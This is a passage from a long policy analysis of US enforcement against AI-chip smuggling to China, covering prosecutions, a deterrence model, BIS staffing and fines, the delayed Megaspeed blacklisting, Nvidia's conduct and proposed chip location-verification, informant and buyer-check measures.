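In a 15 June order that also delayed the trial, Hoyt changed his mind and decided that prosecutors had met their obligations without the White House records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The dispute did not end the prosecution, but it gave defendants in other H200 cases an argument to try.

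The Houston dispute was about evidence the defence wanted to see, but another ruling excluded key evidence from a case. EconoTimes lists that ruling among the results of five federal prosecutions but does not identify the case or the evidence, so its effect is unclear. After such a ruling, prosecutors generally must rely on the remaining evidence, drop charges or appeal before the trial, and an appeal can take many months. Losing evidence can be especially damaging in a diversion case, because proof of what a seller knew often depends on a few messages or documents.

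### When smuggling still pays

A simple model shows how large a penalty has to be to make smuggling unprofitable. Suppose a smuggler buys chips and sells them in China at a markup *m*, a fraction of what they cost. The chance of being caught is *p*. If the authorities catch him, he loses the chips and pays a fine of *k* times their value. On average the deal pays while

(1 − p)m > p(1 + k)

or, rearranged,

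p < m ÷ (1 + k + m)

A smuggler who buys $10 million worth of chips and resells them at a 50 percent markup earns $5 million. If the smuggler is instead caught, loses the chips and is fined twice their value, the loss is $30 million. The deal is therefore profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught is below about 14 percent.

Epoch AI found that smuggled chips could sell for 50 to 100 percent more than the server maker's price. Out of that markup, the smuggler has to pay for transport, brokers and false papers. The table shows the chance of being caught at which the deal becomes unprofitable.

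| Markup | Fine of twice the value | Fine of half the value, as with Bosch | No fine collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 14% | 25% | 33% |
| 100 percent | 25% | 40% | 50% |

Raising the maximum fine has a limited effect in this model. If Congress doubled it to four times the value of the goods, the threshold at a 50 percent markup would fall from 14 to 9 percent. The threshold would not change for a smuggler who could not pay the existing fine. For example, Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", according to Dennis.

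The timing of detection matters more. The model assumes that agents seize the chips, as they did in New Jersey. If investigators learn of a deal only after delivery, the smuggler has already been paid and risks only the fine, so the deal pays while

m > pk

At a 50 percent markup and a fine of twice the value, the chance of being caught needed to make the deal unprofitable rises from 14 to 25 percent. If nobody can collect the fine, the deal is profitable however likely the smuggler is to be caught afterwards. This is a strong argument for checking buyers before shipment, which the November 2026 licence requirement allows BIS to do in five more countries.

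Nobody knows the value of *p*. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, asked The Wire China how many more schemes there were like the one in Houston. Epoch AI's detection rate of 25 percent does not settle the question, because it is an assumption. It also includes diversion that only journalists uncovered and leaves out shipments known to have been stopped. The chance that a successful smuggler is later discovered and penalized is presumably lower than Epoch's rate.

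These figures are only illustrative, and the largest factor they leave out is prison. A businessman with a family and a house in Texas may refuse a deal that looks profitable if it carries even a 5 percent chance of several years in prison. A sentence of a year and a day is a weaker deterrent, especially to someone who expects to make millions.

The model also treats the smuggler as one person, but the people who take the risks may not be the ones who put up the money, as the payments in the Hao Global and Tampa cases suggest. Someone who buys chips with a customer's money loses little if agents seize them, so prison is the main deterrent. The customer in China bears the financial loss but is unlikely ever to be tried in the United States. Foreign organisers can be just as hard to bring to trial. EconoTimes reports that Steven Chang, the former Super Micro manager, lives in Taiwan and remains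 at large.

American penalties can deter US middlemen and perhaps make them more expensive to hire. An organiser abroad will worry more about losing his shipment, or about police in his own country, than about American penalties.

### Whether new agents would pay for themselves

Lutnick told Congress in 2026 that the 290 new enforcement agents would bring in more in fines than they cost. The request also covers 23 support specialists, for a total of nearly $152 million (Roll Call). To break even, each new agent would have to generate about $524,000 in fines a year:

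$152 million ÷ 290 ≈ $524,000

Based on recent averages, penalties could probably cover the cost of the new agents. Applied Materials and Bosch agreed to pay a combined $288 million in the first half of 2026, more than twice the year's enforcement budget of $122 million. Covering the agents' cost would take about four settlements the size of Bosch's each year. If TSMC paid $1 billion, that alone would cover it for more than six years.

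The average penalty revenue per existing agent is a poor guide to how much additional agents would bring in. Two or three large companies account for most of the money, and BIS might well have settled with them without any new staff. A few large cases can also make revenue vary widely from year to year. The Bosch settlement came nearly six years after the first shipments, so agents who start work in 2028 may not produce large fines until the 2030s.

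Fines are also hard to collect in chip smuggling cases, because the companies involved tend to have few assets and their owners may be in prison or abroad. Forfeiture can recover some money. The $30.3 million of equipment detained in New Jersey was worth about a fifth of the new agents' yearly cost, but few shipments are that large, and agents have to find them before they leave the country. If BIS judged its agents by the money they brought in, they would have good reason to investigate a multinational's old sales to Huawei rather than a shell company in Houston.

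BIS does not keep the fines. Federal law generally requires agencies to pay civil penalties into the Treasury, and most criminal fines go to a fund for crime victims. Lutnick's claim can therefore be true for the government as a whole, but BIS would still need Congress to fund the agents' salaries every year. The better reason to hire them is that they would keep chips out of China. If they deterred smugglers and careless sellers, revenue from fines would eventually fall.

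### Higher fines and less guidance

Lawyers and trade specialists worry that BIS is punishing companies more while helping them less. One sign is the slowdown in training that CSIS reported. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and has less contact with industry, and it proposes four steps to keep the compliance burden manageable.

The concern is partly about fairness, since BIS can fine a company for an honest mistake. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agency's early 2026 cases covered highly technical matters such as record-keeping and calculating how much American content a foreign product contains. The rules on AI chips have been even harder to follow, as the dispute over sales to Chinese subsidiaries showed.

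Less guidance could also weaken enforcement, because BIS relies on sellers to notice suspicious orders. A small reseller with no export lawyer might miss the signs that the California company noticed in the Thai case. A higher fine gives the reseller a reason to be careful but no help in recognizing those signs, so it may refuse all orders from Malaysia, including legitimate ones.

Peters has defended the tougher approach. He told a House subcommittee that the risks to American technology had "never been higher" and that his office was stepping up enforcement of every kind, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. The criminal cases give him some support, because people don't need training to know that they should not put serial numbers on dummy servers. BIS has also kept giving advice, publishing guidance on AI chips in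 May 2025 and in May and June 2026.

That defence applies to deliberate smugglers but not to the companies that unknowingly supply them. Training those companies is cheap compared with investigations. Each new agent costs about $524,000, so the money for ten agents would pay for a good deal of training. A seller who learns to recognise a front company can stop an order before the chips leave.

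## The Megaspeed case and the delay in blacklisting it

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that buys AI servers and rents out their computing power. US investigators opened a case on it in 2024, suspecting that it was passing Nvidia chips to China. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company. On 23 November 2026, about 17 months after that visit, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which cuts a company off from nearly all lawful American supplies. By then the Treasury secretary had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay.

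No charges against Megaspeed had been announced by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. Megaspeed has maintained that it follows US export rules.

Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by the end of 2025, or about 147,000 chips at the dollar-to-chip ratio Epoch AI uses for the Super Micro case. Newer reports give larger sums. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report by *The Information* that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China over two years. Reuters found that Megaspeed had more than $13 billion in contracts with Nvidia, according to International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI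 After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026), though the contract total may exceed what was delivered.

At Epoch AI's ratio, $7.5 billion buys 240,000 chips, the same number that people who know a Megaspeed executive gave *The Information*. The two figures are probably the same allegation expressed in dollars and in chips, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. The alleged shipments exceed all of Megaspeed's reported imports up to the end of 2025. If the allegation is true, many of the chips must have arrived in 2026, gone through other buyers or been missing from the import records. Diversion on that scale is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that it has located "substantially" all of the 50,000 chips unaccounted for in its 2025 audit.

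### Why ownership matters

International Business Times reports that sales to Megaspeed would not have been illegal at the time. Under the 2023 ownership rule, this is true only if Megaspeed had no Chinese parent company and its suppliers did not know of any plan to send the chips on.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS gave "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies when it listed them. 7Road is a Chinese video game company, and press reports in 2025 said Megaspeed had split off from it in 2023. The alias doesn't establish who owned Megaspeed when it bought the chips, because a business can keep an old name after its owners change. But anyone checking the customer had good reason to ask for its list of shareholders.

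Megaspeed may also have been renting computing power to Chinese customers, which was generally legal until November 2026. A company in that business would place very large orders, take money from China and have few local customers, and a smuggler's accounts would look much the same. Investigators could tell the two apart only by locating the servers.

### What investigators did in 2024 and 2025

In a joint statement published on 17 November 2026, the Departments of Justice and Commerce said that Commerce had noticed suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion and had opened an investigation in 2024 (Department of Justice, 2026). In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials also carried out an end-use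 check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

The departments did not disclose what the agents found, or whether they saw a data centre or only an office. Megaspeed's group now has listed companies in three countries, so one visit could not have accounted for all of its servers. If BIS could not confirm that Megaspeed was genuine, it could have put the company on the Unverified List, which requires less evidence than the Entity List.

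Even so, by the end of June 2025 BIS had requested Nvidia's sales records and questioned the head of the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

How the case moved between departments is disputed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report based on unnamed officials. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to continue to follow procedure strictly. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

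The reported events don't establish that the lawyer stopped the investigation, though Stanciuc's headline implies he did. The Justice Department asked for the pause, and prosecutors often want a single agency in charge of a criminal case. It is also normal for a company's lawyer to contact investigators who have asked for its records. It was unusual, however, for him to cite the permission of the agents' own superior. An agent who reads such an email may reasonably wonder whether pressing Nvidia would hurt his career, even if the superior then tells him to carry on. Neither the email nor Kessler's reply is public, so it is unclear what Kessler had agreed to.

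Singapore was conducting its own inquiry and asked the United States for help in September 2025, a month after the email. It received "limited information or assistance", according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Public Trust Tracker. This would have seriously hindered Singapore, whose chip prosecutions depend on showing what a buyer told its supplier. Much of that evidence would be in the American supplier's files, and Commerce had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records four months earlier. A year later, BIS put Singapore on its list of high-risk destinations.

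### How a company gets on the Entity List

An interagency body called the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy are members, according to a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2025). Treasury takes part "where appropriate". A majority can add a company, but removing one requires a unanimous vote.

Under the export regulations, the committee can blacklist a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not need proof of a crime. Any member can propose a company, and the committee is supposed to vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. A department that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials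 and eventually to the president. After a vote to add a company, BIS publishes the change as a rule.

On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that four departments and offices had wanted Megaspeed on the list "for months". The table compares his account with the committee's membership.

| Department or office | Votes on listings | Position on Megaspeed before November 2026 |
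|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Yes, as chair | Delayed the listing, according to Bessent |
| State | Yes | In favour, according to Bessent |
| Defense (now also called War) | Yes | In favour, according to Bessent |
| Energy | Yes | Not reported |
| Treasury | Where appropriate | In favour, according to Bessent |
| US Trade Representative | No | In favour, according to Bessent |

If the Treasury had a vote, then State, Defense and Treasury held three of the five votes and could have blacklisted Megaspeed over Commerce's objection. If it did not, State and Defense held two of the four votes and also needed Energy's.

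Bessent's explanation was that "Commerce has the pen". BIS does write the rule, and a listing does not bind exporters until BIS publishes it. But the other departments can force a decision under the procedure, and he did not say whether they had tried to. They may never have made a formal proposal, the chair may have failed to circulate one, or the committee may have voted and BIS not published the result. The dates of any proposal and vote would show which of these happened, and so who was responsible for the delay, but the government has not released them.

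BIS also had a faster tool, the "is informed" letter, which notifies a supplier that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Unlike a listing, the letter binds only the company that receives it. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia told the *Financial Times* it had blocked Megaspeed although the company was not on the Entity List or the subject of such a letter. On 1 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.

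### The argument inside the administration

Bessent spoke the day after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. By then, officials who had argued for blacklisting Megaspeed had reason to say so, and departments that had opposed it had reason to keep quiet. These incentives are grounds for caution about Bessent's account, although the other departments he named do not appear to have contradicted him.

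Rogelberg cites an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent months "undoing" efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable, and that Bessent confronted him in the White House Situation Room after the midterm elections about why Megaspeed had not been blacklisted. Bessent refused to discuss that conversation. According to Public Trust Tracker, President Trump said of Lutnick on 16 November, "He might have delayed it."

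The delay also fits a wider reluctance to restrict sales. According to the *New York Times*, administration officials wanted the software company Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese technology company Tencent. Kessler told them Lutnick was concerned that cancelling would stop a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Lutnick reportedly said he did not understand the rush. Reuters reported that in June 2026 he had also decided against adding more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List.

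Lutnick reportedly told senior White House officials that tighter controls would inflame the trade war with China, and insisted on raising the matter with Trump. This is a legitimate concern for a commerce secretary, and the administration had already suspended its rule on the affiliates of listed companies for a year in November 2025. But it is a weaker reason for sparing Megaspeed, a little-known company registered in Singapore, than for sparing DeepSeek, whose listing would have given China more to object to.

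Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested a different motive at a hearing on 3 December. She pointed to Nvidia's donations to Trump's projects and said that Lutnick's family "evidently" held Nvidia stock (transcript by Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026). She offered no evidence that either had affected the Megaspeed decision.

### Investigators who went to the FBI

Former Commerce officials have described a problem that goes well beyond one company. In mid-November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported that some of them alleged failures to act on evidence of smuggling. CBS News published a second report, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, on 3 December. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt", according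 to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." According to the same passages, Commerce investigators became so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others in 2025 that they began passing cases to the FBI.

The report relies on four anonymous sources, according to International Business Times. Lutnick's spokesman called the allegations "completely false".

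BIS continued to work on some Nvidia chip cases in 2025. Its agents detained the New Jersey shipment that May and the 85 A100s in June, and two agents swore the affidavits against Gong and Yuan later in the year. The former officials may have exaggerated, or the obstruction may have affected some cases much more than others. A shell company in Houston has no advocates in Washington, while an investigation of one of Nvidia's large customers could embarrass Nvidia and interfere with sales that the administration wanted.

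Commerce and Justice answered such criticism in their joint statement, saying they had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor investigations since Trump took office. That is a respectable number for an agency as small as BIS, but it doesn't refute the allegation, because the total would include any case that its agents had quietly given to the FBI.

The departments also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in export control penalties compared with the Biden administration. They did not explain how they calculated the figure, but it cannot refer to total fines, because Seagate alone agreed to pay BIS $300 million in 2023. Eighteen times that is $5.4 billion, while the settlements with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch add up to about $430 million.

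If agents did go to the FBI, the chips may still have received some attention. The FBI can investigate smuggling and has far more people, but it cannot refuse an export licence, send an "is informed" letter or put a company on the Entity List. A criminal case may end in a conviction years later, and until then the suspect remains free to buy more chips.

### The listing of 23 November

BIS filed the rule ten days after Bessent's interview. It covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Six belong to the Megaspeed group, and the seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

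Exporters now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to US export rules, including spare parts and ordinary computers, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Apex because it is an Alibaba subsidiary, so for Apex the change mainly affects other goods.

The committee's stated reason was a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. As Bot Mutiny points out, BIS did not claim that any diversion had taken place. That wording would help Megaspeed in court, but it makes the delay harder to defend. If a risk of diversion was enough in November 2026, BIS needs to explain why the evidence it had in the summer of 2025 was not, since that evidence had already led it to open an investigation, request Nvidia's records and question the chief executive. Investigators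 may have learned something important in between, but neither the joint statement nor the published reason for the listing mentions it.

Commerce might also have waited because prosecutors asked it to. A listing warns a suspect, who may then destroy records or move money. That justifies secrecy early in an investigation, but much less so after agents have arrived with the local police and interviewed the chief executive. Megaspeed knew from June 2025 that it was under suspicion, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it. The departments did not give this reason in their joint statement, although they had a strong incentive to do so.

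### What Nvidia knew and when

When Huang resigned on 12 November, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). The board reinstated him on 23 November, the day BIS filed the Megaspeed listing. Nvidia said the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

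These contacts make the criminal investigation more awkward. Prosecutors looking into Megaspeed will need to examine what its supplier knew, while senior members of the same administration have vouched for the supplier's chief executive. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That may well be correct, but Megaspeed's defence lawyers could use it to argue that if the seller had no reason to suspect diversion, the evidence of diversion must be thin.

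Congress questioned Huang twice in the first week of December. In an 11-hour closed interview on 1 December, he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In May 2025, the month Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

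Gioino describes a summary of the closed interview that the committee's Republican majority published. According to the summary, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, how much it had earned from the sales or why it had stopped them. Huang had more reason to remember Megaspeed than most customers, since few have contracts worth $13 billion and someone at Nvidia decided in June 2025 that Megaspeed was too risky to supply.

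Huang's ignorance would be only a partial defence for Nvidia, because deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge under the export rules. An "is informed" letter would have required Nvidia to get a licence to supply Megaspeed, whatever it believed about the customer. Meeks has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its national security concerns. Nvidia had received no formal warning, but federal investigators' request for details of all its sales to Megaspeed was a fairly clear sign of concern, and Nvidia blocked the customer within weeks of receiving it.

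That private block was probably the most effective step anyone took in 2025, but it had gaps. At the Senate hearing, Huang said Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed's affiliates, including some it had learned about only from recent press reports and so could not have blocked earlier. Nvidia also sells most of its chips through server makers, and its sales policy does not bind resellers who already have stock. A listing would have applied to server makers and resellers too, including foreign traders.

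Nvidia's board has since formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance, and the company is looking for its first chief compliance officer.

### What more staff could have changed

BIS opened the Megaspeed case at some point in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's records in May 2025. Chips kept arriving during this delay, which lasted at least four months and may have lasted more than a year. Agents with about 23 cases each can easily leave a case untouched for weeks, so more agents might have shortened the delay. Extra staff could have done the most good at this stage, since a warning to Nvidia in mid-2024 might have prevented billions of dollars in sales.

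A larger staff could also have checked the servers more thoroughly. If 50,000 of 147,000 chips had been missing, as Nvidia's audit first suggested, an inspector who asked to see ten chips chosen at random would have had a 98 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector would have needed a full list of serial numbers and access to every site, including some outside Singapore. An analyst could have searched company registers for Megaspeed's affiliates. A small team could do this work. Five people for three months would cost about $600,000, based on BIS's average of $484,000 for each new enforcement position, which is a tiny fraction of the hardware's value.

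After June 2025, the main obstacles were officials' decisions rather than a lack of agents. BIS had enough staff to send Nvidia's partners a letter, or to hold a vote of four or five departments and publish a short rule. When senior officials wanted the listing, the existing staff completed it within days. More agents would not have helped Singapore if their superiors had not allowed them to share what they knew. The reported email from Nvidia's lawyer would have been just as awkward for a larger team.

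More staff might have made the delay more visible without shortening it, as the same officials would have left a stronger file unused. But Commerce would have found it much harder to justify waiting if agents had been able to report in July 2025 that a third of the servers were missing.

It is unclear how many chips an earlier listing would have kept out of China. The published import figures are not broken down by month, so only the government and the companies could know how much hardware reached Megaspeed after Nvidia's block. If the block worked, a listing in July 2025 would have stopped only supplies from resellers and other manufacturers. If large deliveries continued, as the $7.5 billion allegation seems to imply, the delay let many more chips reach China.

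The listing does little about the servers Megaspeed already has. It makes them harder to repair and upgrade, but does not require the company to return anything. The November 2026 rule on remote access relies mainly on the threat of losing future American supplies, which means little to Megaspeed because it has already lost them.

Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

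## Measures that could do part of the inspectors' work

BIS could catch more diversion per official if chips provided evidence of their location, if sellers checked buyers more thoroughly, or if informants and trade data helped agents find diverted chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten methods. They prefer those that leave most of the work to private companies, because they expect BIS to stay short of staff even with the $450 million budget. Their ratings are judgements rather than test results. All ten methods still need officials to investigate suspicious findings and act on them.

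### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification provides evidence of a chip's approximate location. GPS would be more precise, but satellite signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. They are also easy to fake, for as little as an estimated $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

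Brass and Aarne propose timing messages instead. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key stored in its hardware. The answer identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, so for a round trip of 10 milliseconds

maximum distance = 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

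In practice the chip must be nearer, because light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That lowers the limit to 1,000 km, and cables rarely run straight, which reduces it further.

A fast answer proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little because the network may just be busy. For chips in Malaysia, a fast answer to a server in Singapore is enough to rule out mainland China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and 26 through fibre, while a chip in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, could answer in a few. Taiwan is harder because the mainland is only about 130 km away at the nearest point, and a signal could make that round trip in under a millisecond.

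Estimating a chip's position takes several landmarks. An unsigned technical memo, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how each landmark times about 20 exchanges with the chip and keeps the shortest time. The landmark converts that time into a distance, using delays it has measured to other servers at known places. The chip should be where circles drawn at these distances around the landmarks overlap. The memo cites tests with errors of around 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), the source of the American result, reached that accuracy across much of the area it covered. Brass and Aarne give a wider range, from 10 to 1,000 km depending on the method. The tests located ordinary computers on the internet, not AI chips.

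Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary version for H100s, and they think the method could be in use within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years.

### Cheating and silence

Congestion or an odd network route can make an honest owner's chip look too far away. The memo therefore recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before opening an investigation.

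A smuggler could try to defeat a location check by making a distant chip look near. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, and a cheap computer in Johor could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They propose identifying chips by hardware "fingerprints" instead, which worked up to 100 percent of the time in small tests. A smuggler could also use a private fibre line, which is faster than the public internet and so makes the chip seem closer than it is. This could fool a system that relies on typical delays, but even a private line could not carry an answer from Shenzhen to Singapore in 10 milliseconds.

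Smugglers may not need either trick, because they can leave the chips offline. A boxed server can't respond, so the method detects nothing between export and installation. If a buyer diverts servers before installing them, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, officials would learn only that the chips had never come online. That is still useful, since nonworking dummies could not respond either.

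Some chips stop responding because they have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year, or nearly nine a week. Investigators would do better to look for hundreds of chips that stop responding together than to investigate each one. They would also need a registry of each chip's owner and approved location, which BIS does not have.

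The method does very little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install the software. Lawful owners elsewhere could install it on chips they already have, and suppliers could require them to do so before selling them more. The method also cannot identify remote users, so a chip in Johor passes the test even if a Chinese company rents it.

### Nvidia's software and the objections

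Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence. According to Avellar and Grunewald, its location check uses signal delays to servers that Nvidia runs. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) and covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a large trial but a small part of the market, since Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported about 147,000 chips.

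The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but perhaps not a front company posing as a manufacturer or a university. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. BIS may therefore see the results only when it asks for them, and it would need to be sure the customer had not altered them.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the proposed tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that tracking was feasible for the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said they never put this in writing. Fleet Intelligence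 makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, although it is a tool for cooperative customers and does not have to withstand determined attempts to evade tracking.

The security objection is stronger. Data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside, and owners would have to let the landmarks' messages through. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, replies that a software update would add no new hardware vulnerabilities. The software could still have flaws, so it should do as little as possible beyond answering those messages.

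Brass and Aarne argue that the method lets owners prove roughly where their chips are without allowing invasive monitoring. A country-level location reveals nothing about the models or data on the chip. Their paper also discusses "region locking", which would slow or disable a chip that failed the test, and a foreign buyer could reasonably worry that the US government would add this later. Supporters answer that better tracking would let BIS approve more exports, which would matter to a Malaysian company that now needs a licence for every purchase.

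### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton's version, as introduced, gave exporters 180 days to add location verification and required them to report diversion or tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026. Its text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country.

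Under the Act, Commerce could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site or, according to Newsroom America, statements from companies instead of a signal test. This choice largely determines how much work the Act would save. Site audits would need inspectors, whom BIS lacks, or private auditors that it would have to supervise. Rehman also objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or unannounced, so a buyer could prepare for them. Company statements would resemble the certificates that the buyers in the Thai case signed.

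The House text covers reexports and transfers within a country, so it could apply to some chips already abroad when their owners resell them openly, but smugglers would ignore it.

The committee's vote was unanimous, but the bill had not become law by early December. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence policy bill. In July it was expected to go into the Senate version, along with two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to a news report reproduced by Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the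 chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). That improves the Act's chances, but even if Congress passed it that month, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### Paying informants

Several people noticed the relabelling at the New Jersey warehouse but apparently did not report it. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would give such people a reason to call BIS by creating rewards and legal protection for those who report export violations, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed the bill with changes on 20 May 2026. The House had yet to consider it as of 21 May, the date of the last action Congress Docket records.

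Mike Rounds, a Republican sponsor quoted by Senator Warner's office (2026), said the rewards would strengthen BIS's enforcement by encouraging people with credible information to report it. The rewards may work best inside companies, where staff can see emails and contracts that inspectors would not think to request. But smugglers can also pay employees to stay quiet, as one allegedly did with a Super Micro manager in the Keelung case.

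Both the size of the rewards and the source of the money matter. The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. On those terms, an informant whose tip led to the $252 million Applied Materials settlement would receive at least $25 million, while one who reported a shell company with no assets might receive nothing. For chip smuggling, it would make sense to reward tips that lead agents to stop a shipment, even if nobody pays a fine.

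BIS would also need people to read the tips and discard the false ones, some of which would come from competitors and angry former employees. A good tip can still save a lot of work, as the warehouse company's information did in New Jersey.

### What sellers could check

Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many go through server builders, a few large distributors and many more small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald say exporters mostly check buyers by collecting records such as company names, addresses and financial statements. For risky orders, the two recommend also checking the real owners, the directors and the site where the chips will run, and searching for links to restricted companies. Exporters can do much of that search with commercial databases, although a new front company may not appear in them.

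A seller could also record serial numbers and follow a sample of chips through invoices, transport records and the buyer's stock list. Avellar and Grunewald rate such document checks low because moderately skilled smugglers can forge the papers. They rate random returns much higher, in which BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or other US office. An owner whose chips are in Shenzhen would struggle to meet the deadline. BIS would not have to send an inspector, but the embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

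Private auditors could visit sites, direct staff through a data centre by live video or review a seller's customer checks. BIS has no system for accrediting them. Such a system would have to prevent arrangements like the one alleged in the Super Micro case, where a manager found a "friendly" auditor. If BIS assigned each auditor and the seller paid a fixed fee, auditors would have less reason to please the companies they check.

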